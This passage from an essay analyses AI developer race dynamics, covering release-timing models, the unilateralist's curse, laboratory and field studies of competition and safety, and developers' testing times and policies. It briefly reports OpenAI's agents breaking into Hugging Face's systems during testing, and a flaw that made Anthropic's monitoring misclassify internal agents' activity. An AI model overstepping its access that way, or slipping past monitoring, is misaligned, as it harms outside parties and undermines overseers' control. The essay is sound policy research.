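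A monopolist may also release too early, because it wants revenue sooner and ignores harm to the public. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* separates this effect from the effect of competition. In its numerical example, the best release date for society is 2.64 units of time after development starts. A monopolist would release at 2.40 and two competing firms at 0.38, so competition accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between 2.64 and 0.38. The share is this high partly because further development makes the system both better and safer in this model, so a monopolist that cares only about quality still waits almost long enough. It would not have that reason to wait if the danger came from a fault that customers never notice.

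Finally, the benefits may justify the risk. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development mainly because he expects it to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people alive today. Suppose a medical system would save 1,000 lives a month but has a 1 percent chance of a failure that would kill 20,000 people. Another month of testing could prevent at most 200 expected deaths, so immediate release would be right even for a developer with no rivals.

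### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also disagree honestly about whether a system is safe, and then the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but his decision alone was enough to start the plague that followed.

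Suppose five developers could each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. With one developer the chance would be 10 percent, and with ten it would be 65 percent. For N developers that each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

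There is no race in this example. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse affects even people who care only about the common good and whose errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Dangerous releases would still become more common as more companies entered the field, as some race models also predict. But the curse, unlike a race, gives a developer no reason to test less when a rival is about to launch.

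A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, replies that rational developers would allow for the problem. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases the system, which suggests that the other four think it is dangerous. For example, a system might start with a 50 percent chance of being safe, and each developer might judge correctly 90 percent of the time. If one developer judges it safe and four judge it dangerous, the chance that it is safe is 1 in 730.

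However, if all five held back for this reason, the lack of a release would no longer show what they thought. In the post's equilibrium, a developer with a favourable judgement therefore releases only some of the time. With these numbers, and if a wrong release is as bad as a wrong delay, it releases about half the time. The chance that somebody releases a dangerous system then falls from 41 to 23 percent.

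Bostrom and colleagues discuss similar reasoning but doubt that people can often follow it in practice. Following it is especially hard for AI developers, because a rival's silence is a warning only if the rival has a comparable system ready and has chosen to hold it back. Outsiders may not be able to tell such a rival from one that is still building its system.

If the five developers voted and followed the majority, they would release a dangerous system only 0.9 percent of the time. If each developer had a veto instead, and they misjudged safe systems as often as dangerous ones, at least one of them would block a safe system 41 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If they relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong 10 percent of the time, and a vote would not help.

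### Do private and social incentives diverge?

Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, describes the race as a coordination problem, in which people may privately think the haste is mad but don't want to hold back while others move ahead. Barnett disputes this in a comment on the essay. He argues that if AI caused human extinction, it would kill the developers' own engineers and investors too, and that the benefits of AI would spread far beyond the company that came first. Each developer's private calculation would therefore already include much of what matters to society. On this view, developers appear to race because they disagree about the danger and the value of economic growth.

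The argument works if a developer receives the same share of the benefits as of the harm. Suppose a release would bring the world benefits of 1,000 and expected harm of 1,500, and the developer's share of each is 1 percent. It expects to lose 5 (10 − 15), so it waits, which is also best for society. But if being first would also win it customers worth 8 from its rivals, it expects to gain 3 and releases. The expected loss to the world is still 500, because the developer's extra 8 comes from its rivals.

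Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a single planner weighs growth against the risk of extinction. As *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* points out, the model leaves out strategic interaction between firms, so it cannot show that that interaction matters little. Barnett's argument is also weaker for smaller accidents, which a developer can survive while outsiders bear most of the loss, though it is stronger where a lead brings little lasting advantage. A developer that received a smaller share of the benefits than of the harm might even release too late.

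Researchers could test his view. If haste comes from developers' beliefs about how dangerous AI is, those that think it is very dangerous should move more slowly than those that don't, whatever their rivals do. If it comes from competition, worried developers should keep pace with unworried ones and lobby for limits that bind everybody.

### Five tests

| Test | Evidence for a harmful race | Evidence against |
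|---|---|---|
| Precautions fall when a rival draws near | Developers cut testing after a rival's surprise launch | They test just as briefly when no rival is close |
| The developer would have waited had others waited | Its earlier plans allowed more time, or it sought a binding limit on everyone | It turned down such a limit, or saw no need for more testing |
| The added risk falls on others | Rivals or the public bear most of the expected loss | The developer bears most of it, directly or through liability |
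| More testing would probably have found the fault | Testers who do not know the fault find it in the time that the developer cut | They miss it, or it appears only after long use |
| A common rule changes conduct where private resolve did not | Developers test for longer once a rule binds them all, after pledges had failed | They test no longer than before, or one company's pledge had already been enough |

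Some of the evidence offered for a race passes none of these tests. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* predicts that releases will cluster and cites four leading models that it says came out within six days in November 2025, although the dates it gives for three of them run from 17 to 24 November. The developers may have launched together because they got new chips at the same time, and release dates do not show how long anyone tested the models. The paper also notes that the gap between OpenAI's successive models shrank from 29 months to four, but faster technical progress could explain that too.

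It would be better evidence if developers took fewer precautions as a rival got closer, since neither the unilateralist's curse nor steady overconfidence predicts that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found a related pattern in a laboratory game, where players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race. A tragedy of the commons is still possible if precautions do not change, because the five developers in the opening example release early whether or not anyone else does. A steady level of testing would be evidence mainly against one of the three reasons to hurry in Gan's model, the contest for first place, and less against the other two, impatience and the harm that developers impose on one another.

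The same example makes it harder to tell whether a developer would have waited, because those five developers would wait only under a rule that bound them all. The best evidence is plans and messages from before the release, because a company that has had an accident benefits from saying that pressure from rivals made it release.

A rival's response to restraint is also hard to predict. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model with Armstrong and others, argues in another comment on Sharpe's essay that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave less room for safety work. Another commenter replies that the rival might gain a lead big enough to be careful, feel less need to hurry, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. An investigator could look for these responses after any real pause.

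Investigators have to compare the developer's losses with everyone else's to find out who bears the added risk. During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the incident. OpenAI therefore bore some of the loss, but the test depends on its share of the total. A race can also be harmful when the racers bear most of the risk themselves. Fishing crews mainly endangered themselves, and they still became safer under quotas.

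To check whether more testing would have found the fault behind an accident, investigators could give the released version to teams of testers who know nothing about the accident, and allow them only the time that the developer cut. Investigators who already know where to look can too easily assume that more testing would have found the fault. If seven of ten teams found it, more testing before release would probably have caught it. The testers would also need the right kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time and deeper access each help evaluators find dangers they would otherwise miss.

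Finding some faults depends more on access than on time. While working inside Anthropic, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that changing one setting could make the company's monitoring misclassify its internal agents' activity. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so a longer test from outside might well have missed it.

A change in developers' conduct under a common rule is, on its own, the weakest evidence of a race. A rule that requires more testing would also restrain an overconfident developer, and a majority vote reduces the unilateralist's curse even when there is no race. The change points to a race only if there is also evidence that the developers wanted to wait but would have lost too much by waiting alone.

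### A study with invented numbers

Suppose researchers collect 80 releases and count the days each developer spent on testing. They note whether a rival launched a competing system in the first two weeks of testing. (Counting launches over the whole test would mislead them, because a longer test leaves more time for a rival to launch.) Halfway through the study, a common rule begins to require at least 30 days of testing. The average results are:

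| | No rival launch | Rival launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 days | 22 days | −18 days |
| After the rule | 42 days | 36 days | −6 days |
| Change | +2 days | +14 days | +12 days |

Before the rule, a rival's launch was associated with 18 fewer days of testing. Afterwards the gap was 6 days, so the rule's estimated effect was to shrink it by 12 days. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts changes that affected all releases equally, such as the 2 extra days of testing among developers with no rival launch. Birkenbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between fisheries with and without catch shares.

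The lost days matter only if testing finds faults. If faults are as common and as easy to find as in the previous section's first example, cutting testing from 40 days to 22 would raise the chance of releasing a faulty system from about 8 percent to about 12 percent.

With 20 releases in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 12 days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate runs from about 1.5 to 22.5 days. With only five releases in each group, it runs from about −9 to 33 days, so the researchers could not tell whether the rule had helped. Five developers that each made four major releases a year would take four years to produce the 80 releases.

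The comparison could also mislead for other reasons. Developers may answer a rival's launch with a minor update that needs little testing, so the researchers should compare releases of similar size. A new rule often follows an accident, and the accident might have made developers more careful even without the rule, especially those that had been less careful before. Days of testing are also a crude measure of care, because a large team can do more in 20 days than a small one does in 40.

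The 30-day minimum would lengthen the shortest tests automatically, so the gap would shrink even if carelessness had kept them short. A developer that is exempt from the rule but competes with companies that must follow it would provide a clearer comparison. If that developer also tested for longer, lighter pressure from rivals would be a likely reason. No change would be harder to interpret, because a developer for which early release is a dominant strategy would release early whatever its rivals did.

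### The data and their biases

The study would need records that are scattered among developers, governments and the public:

| Data | Where they are |
|---|---|
| Release dates | Public |
| Time given to outside evaluators | Public for some releases |
| Safety reports from before release | With regulators, for companies that signed the European Union's code of practice |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal deployment | With California's Office of Emergency Services |
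| Start of testing, version tested and first internal use | Mostly inside companies |
| Planned release dates, requests for delay and forecasts of rivals' launches | Mostly inside companies |
| Losses to outsiders | Partly public, through victims and courts |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the European reports, which cover a developer's risk analysis, its safeguards and any outside evaluations. California's law SB 53 requires the summaries of internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Either set could help researchers if governments gave them access, but neither need contain what a developer expected its rivals to do.

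Developers choose whether to publish their testing times. Anthropic published the fact that two outside evaluators had less than a week with its Claude Sonnet 4.5, which allowed Charnock and colleagues to report it. Critics have no such figure for a company that publishes nothing, so the more open company may look hastier.

A list of releases also leaves out systems that developers have cancelled or are still holding back. If ten systems were ready and developers withheld four as unsafe, the list would show only the other six, making developers look less cautious than they were. Accident records have a similar gap because near misses, unlike disasters, may never be investigated or made public.

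Evaluators who work inside a company could fill some of these gaps by interviewing staff and reading internal messages. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that while such assessments are voluntary, companies that take part face legal and reputational risks that companies that refuse avoid. To make companies more willing to take part, it suggests contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Developers with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw, and the published assessments would then make the industry look safer than it is.

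## Experiments and natural experiments on racing

Researchers cannot rerun an AI release without the rivals, but they can put people into small artificial races and vary the risk or the rules. Field researchers can also compare professionals who face more competition with others who face less. Most of these studies are not about AI, but they test the models' assumptions about how people behave.

### A race in which players risk only their own winnings

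In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point that round if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6.

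The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

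Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players made unsafe moves about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe moves.

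The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made no difference. The first three rows below give one player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The last row shows what players did from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
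| One unsafe move against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Share of moves that were unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

A single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that is always safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one such move in nine rounds carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected result from 59 to 99. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent therefore hardly changes the reward for getting slightly ahead. The increase matters much more to players who are unsafe in every round, but each of them may be afraid to stop first. The failed prediction is weak evidence that danger doesn't restrain people, because the design left players a low-risk way to win at every level of danger.

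Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing that people had not behaved as their model predicted. Its players played less safely than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. The group played after the other two had finished, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

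The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody had committed to testing. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players tended to make an unsafe move after a rival did. In the two fullest versions, the coefficients on the rival's last move are 0.64 and 0.61, so the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. A player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose the unsafe one about 65 percent of the time after a rival's unsafe move.

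Part of that pattern may come from chance pairings of two players who both like taking risks, since each will seem to be answering the other's unsafe moves. When Fernández Domingos and Han account for each pair's general level of unsafe play, in a regression they had planned in advance, the coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). They also caution that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the regressions cannot isolate the effect of a rival's last move.

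The evidence that falling behind makes players move unsafely is even weaker. When both players had just moved safely, a player who was behind was more likely to move unsafely next, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). It also doesn't extend to players who had just moved unsafely, who were estimated to be, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again when they were ahead. Developers that take risks to build a lead would require different policies from those that take risks to catch up, and this experiment doesn't show which is more common.

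Most importantly, one player's setback never hurt the other, whose only loss was a better chance at the prize. The experiment therefore includes the contest from Gan's model but not the shared hazard, in which one careless player could ruin both, so it tests a race rather than a tragedy of the commons. Players could still make each other worse off. At the two higher levels of risk, pairs that were always unsafe did much worse than pairs that were always safe.

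### A disaster that strikes everybody

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied that decision without a race. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 set aside, so nobody could lose their own money. The students did not know the experiment was about climate change.

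Students first announced a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. They then bought their chips without seeing what others bought. In some groups, the students knew that 150 chips would prevent the disaster. In others, a spinning wheel set the threshold afterwards, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The wheel could also set the size of the loss, between €10 and €20.

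| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average number of chips bought | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was uncertain | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

When the threshold was known, each student could see that buying too few chips would lose them money. If everyone bought 15 chips, each ended with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. A student who kept back one expensive chip would save €1 but cause a loss of €15. The two groups that failed did so because one member in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

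When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, an extra chip within that range lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the student who bought it. Including the chip's ordinary return, it was worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the ten students together, while an expensive chip cost €1. Buying all 200 chips would have made the group completely safe and left each student with €30, but no group came close to doing so.

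The game was a stag hunt when students knew the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma when they were uncertain about it. Students who knew the threshold used their pledges to coordinate. Those who didn't used them mainly to encourage others, pledging slightly more on average but then buying about half as much. A voluntary commitment by an AI developer could serve either purpose, and its wording would not reveal which.

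In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to destroy cooperation. An expensive chip costs the student who buys it 95 cents after the ordinary return, so it is worth buying only if it lowers that student's expected loss by at least 95 cents. With €15 at stake, this requires the possible thresholds to span no more than about 16 chips.

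The groups behaved much as this calculation predicted. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten avoided disaster for certain and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group failed. The results for a known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so the new evidence comes from the intermediate ranges.

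These results suggest that fear of a common disaster will not restrain AI developers by itself. An error of 7 percent either way in the estimated threshold was enough to end cooperation, and no developer knows to within 7 percent how much testing a new system needs. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, so developers may not need to agree on exactly how bad a disaster would be. But the students all knew the same odds of disaster, whereas AI developers disagree about them.

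The students did not give up altogether, however. When the threshold was uncertain, more than a third of them bought exactly ten chips, the cheap ones. An AI industry in the same position might take every cheap precaution and skip the expensive months of testing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that in later experiments, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing none, so a vague warning of catastrophe is better than no warning.

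Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real money only once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas real developers deal with one another for years. On the other hand, a student who held back chips saved money but gained no lead over the others. The groups failed even without the prize for coming first that an AI race would add.

### What happens in simulated AI races

Neither experiment lets players sign a treaty, spy on a rival or appeal to a government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that allows all three. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices, and they divide their AI research between stronger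 systems and safety. The strongest systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, a safety check, usually a dice roll, determines how the story ends.

Three facilitators looked back on 43 games they had run between 2020 and 2024. The companies raced almost every time research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but those close to winning put off safety research until the last moment or tried to get governments to share its cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the strongest system a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

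Ignorance of the danger is an unlikely explanation, because in at least 25 of the games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players also tried to get governments to coordinate safety spending, which fits the five-developer example, where a developer will not wait alone but would accept a limit that applied to everyone.

Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. After the teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a danger that most models of the race leave out.

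The design of the game makes these results hard to interpret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the race between companies is partly an assumption. The three facilitators also helped to design the game, judged the outcome of players' moves and co-wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Several teams often reached the strongest systems on the final turn, when a team that waited had no later chance to release its system. Players also suffered no real harm if the dice came up badly.

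Role-play is better at showing what could happen than how often it would. It can reveal a weakness in a treaty that its drafters missed, or a move such as the runner-up's attack. The 43 games had no comparison that could measure the effect of competition. For that, researchers would have to randomly assign players to games with one company or two, and have people who do not know the study's purpose record which teams wait.

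### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment captured. Researchers can therefore check whether teams in a hurry do worse work, which nobody can yet do for AI releases.

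Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how important each protein structure would have looked before anyone started on it. They predicted how many citations it would receive from facts scientists would have known at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. That would put a typical structure at the 90th percentile below roughly three-quarters of those at the 10th.

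Important proteins may also be harder to work on, which could explain the poor quality of their structures, but adjusting for difficulty barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also compared structural genomics teams, which governments fund to deposit a wide variety of structures, with other scientists. The structural genomics teams publish about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for the others, so they have less reason to fear that a rival will finish first. Quality fell more steeply for promising structures among the scientists who compete, whereas difficulty alone should have produced the same decline in both groups.

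The comparison is imperfect because government-funded teams may also differ in their equipment and methods, and they did not end up in those jobs at random. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Scientists in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks if competition was strong. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but here the two agree.

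This is the best field evidence that professionals take less care when a rival may be close. It would pass the first of the five tests in the previous section, and the comparison with structural genomics partly tests whether scientists would have waited without rivals. Some of the harm also falls on later scientists, who rely on the structures. Follow-up work eventually made up most of the lost quality, but it usually required a completely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work for 19,000 to 55,000 structures, at about $120,000 each, has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

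Publishing first in these races brings a modest advantage. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. If scientists rush for an advantage of this size, AI developers that expect a decisive one may rush more. But an AI developer also has more to lose from a visible failure than a biologist has from a low-quality protein structure.

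### Lenient garages and safe airlines

Competition can also weaken safety when there is no prize for speed. In many parts of the United States, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Owners want their cars to pass, so a garage can please its customers by breaking the rules, while the exhaust harms everybody else. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

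A high pass rate is only indirect evidence of leniency, because cars may be cleaner in places with many garages. Leniency is more plausible because garages lost customers after failing their cars, which gave them a reason to pass cars that should have failed. Price limits probably added to this pressure, because garages that cannot offer a cheaper test have to compete in other ways.

All the garages had to apply the same rule, but competition among them weakened its enforcement. If AI developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators, an evaluator known for finding faults could lose business in the same way. A common rule for AI would therefore need inspectors whose income does not depend on the companies they inspect.

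American airlines are the usual counterexample to the claim that competition erodes safety. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control over domestic fares and routes, and new airlines entered the market. Critics warned that price wars would lead to poor maintenance and tired crews, but accident rates continued to fall. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

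But the decline had begun long before 1978, and better aircraft and navigation would probably have continued it under any system of fares. Without a comparable group of airlines that stayed regulated, nobody can tell whether accidents would have fallen faster under continued regulation. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a moderate effect would be hard to detect. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Financial pressure may therefore have reduced safety at some airlines while the industry as a whole became safer.

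Deregulation removed the limits on fares but left safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration still certified aircraft and inspected airlines, so an airline could not legally cut its fares by skipping required maintenance. Passengers could also see which airlines crashed. The airline record therefore shows that safety can improve under strong competition when there is a safety regulator, but it provides little evidence about an industry without one.

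### How well they stand in for AI companies

The participants in the laboratory experiments played for small sums, and those in the online race had two minutes for each decision. An AI company decides over months and has lawyers, a board and safety staff who can object. It also has investors and far more to gain from winning. These differences could make a company either more or less careful than a student, so we can't infer the size of an effect in the industry from its size in the laboratory.

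The experiments are more realistic than they seem in one respect. A setback in the online race took only what a player had earned, and a player who lost the race would have earned very little anyway. Likewise, a company whose system causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns, and the leaders of a company about to fall out of the race may feel it has little left to protect. The comparison doesn't hold if the leaders believe the disaster could kill them.

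The scientists and garage owners had real careers and money at stake. Their main similarity to AI developers is that their customers could not easily see the fault. A driver does not notice the extra exhaust from a car that should have failed its emissions test, and a reader of a scientific paper may not know that another month's work would have produced a sharper structure. A rare failure mode in an AI system is similarly hidden until it causes harm. Airlines are a better guide to faults that customers notice at once, such as a coding assistant that keeps breaking programs. Competition may well improve safety for those faults.

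The biologists' mistakes were also corrected comparatively easily, because other researchers could repeat the experiments. Their haste is good evidence of how developers might behave before a release, but it can't show how much harm that behaviour would do if the first serious failure were irreversible.

None of these studies combines a large prize for coming first with a disaster that ruins every competitor. The fishing quota study, in which a rule removed the reward for hurrying, is still the field study that comes closest to testing a remedy. An experiment could combine the two by changing Fernández Domingos and Han's game so that one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings. Han's earlier model predicts that this change alone would make little difference in a short race. In another version, experimenters could tell players in advance how many unsafe moves they could make between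 them before disaster struck. That would show whether a prize for coming first destroys the cooperation that a known threshold produced among Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

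## Developers' testing times and written policies

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers just days to look for dangers in its newest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the few days for the o3 model with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, released in March 2023. Testing revealed some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. The word "reckless" in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* comes from a current tester, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

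### Can a week replace six months?

Suppose, as in the earlier example of release timing, that each month of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding a serious fault. Six months of testing would then find the fault 98 percent of the time, and one week would find it about 15 percent of the time. To match six months of testing in one week, testers would need tools about 26 times as fast.

OpenAI replied that its tools had improved. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for dangers that testers already know about. A capability that took two months to find in GPT-4 may take an afternoon to check for in a later model, because a test for it now exists. But running existing tests faster will not reveal a new kind of danger that none of them covers.

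Besides complaints about testing time, The Decoder's account includes two about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone misuse them, for instance to make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gives one such result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this kind of test and that it documents its methods openly. The other complaint was that testers often examined a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model that the company later changed. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

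The people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. It had faced much weaker competition when it tested GPT-4, so the two models fit the pattern in the first of the five tests, that precautions fall as rivals get closer. But two releases are a very small sample, and other things had changed besides competition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If it released 12 updates a year and tested each for two weeks, that would add up to 24 weeks of testing, almost as much as GPT-4 got. Two weeks might be enough for an update that changed little, but that wouldn't justify testing a much more capable model so briefly.

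Frequent short tests can also take time away from deeper ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had led staff to run frequent evaluations when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

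Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and articles in several other outlets repeated the figures, but they all relied on the same newspaper report. The eight people were well placed to know how many days they had, though they may have known less about the reasons.

### What is known about 2026

Comparable figures for 2026 models are scarce. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, according to AFP.

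Nearly four weeks therefore passed between the warning and the release. That is much longer than the few days of 2025, but it leaves out the evaluations OpenAI ran before the warning. OpenAI also already suspected that Astra was dangerous, so the four weeks are weak evidence of how long it tests models that raise no such concern.

OpenAI also accepted a computing overhead of about 20 percent for its new monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to volunteer for this, though OpenAI was under scrutiny because its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders still know little about who does the safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026,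 *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model internally to improve future ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own. The company is thus asking for a common wait at least four times as long as the one it has set itself, as a developer would if it wanted to wait but feared waiting alone. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 14-day wait applies to every model that advances capability and the longer one only to large advances. Anthropic may also have started with a short wait because the idea is new.

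### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Written policies can show how a company expects to respond to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The first version, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group reviews them, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

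The 2025 version also covers what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It sets itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
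- It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The third condition makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can already get help from a rival's unprotected system, a second system with weak safeguards adds little to what he can do. But each release can add its own danger of an accident, as in the five-developer example. Applied strictly, the condition would let OpenAI relax some safeguards against misuse but very few against accidents.

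The fourth condition should stop developers from lowering their safeguards in response to one another, provided they judge each other accurately. Suppose two developers both have safeguards that rate 9 out of 10. If each promises to stay above the other, neither has grounds to lower its safeguards first. But suppose each sees the other's safeguards as two points weaker than they are, and keeps its own just one point above what it sees. The first developer sees a 7 and drops to 8. The second sees that 8 as a 6 and drops to 7, and the first can then drop to 6. Each still believes it is the more careful one, and each step may look too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully.

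A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't fully specify the level of assurance. The clause on rivals has the same weakness, since OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition and outsiders could check only the public acknowledgement.

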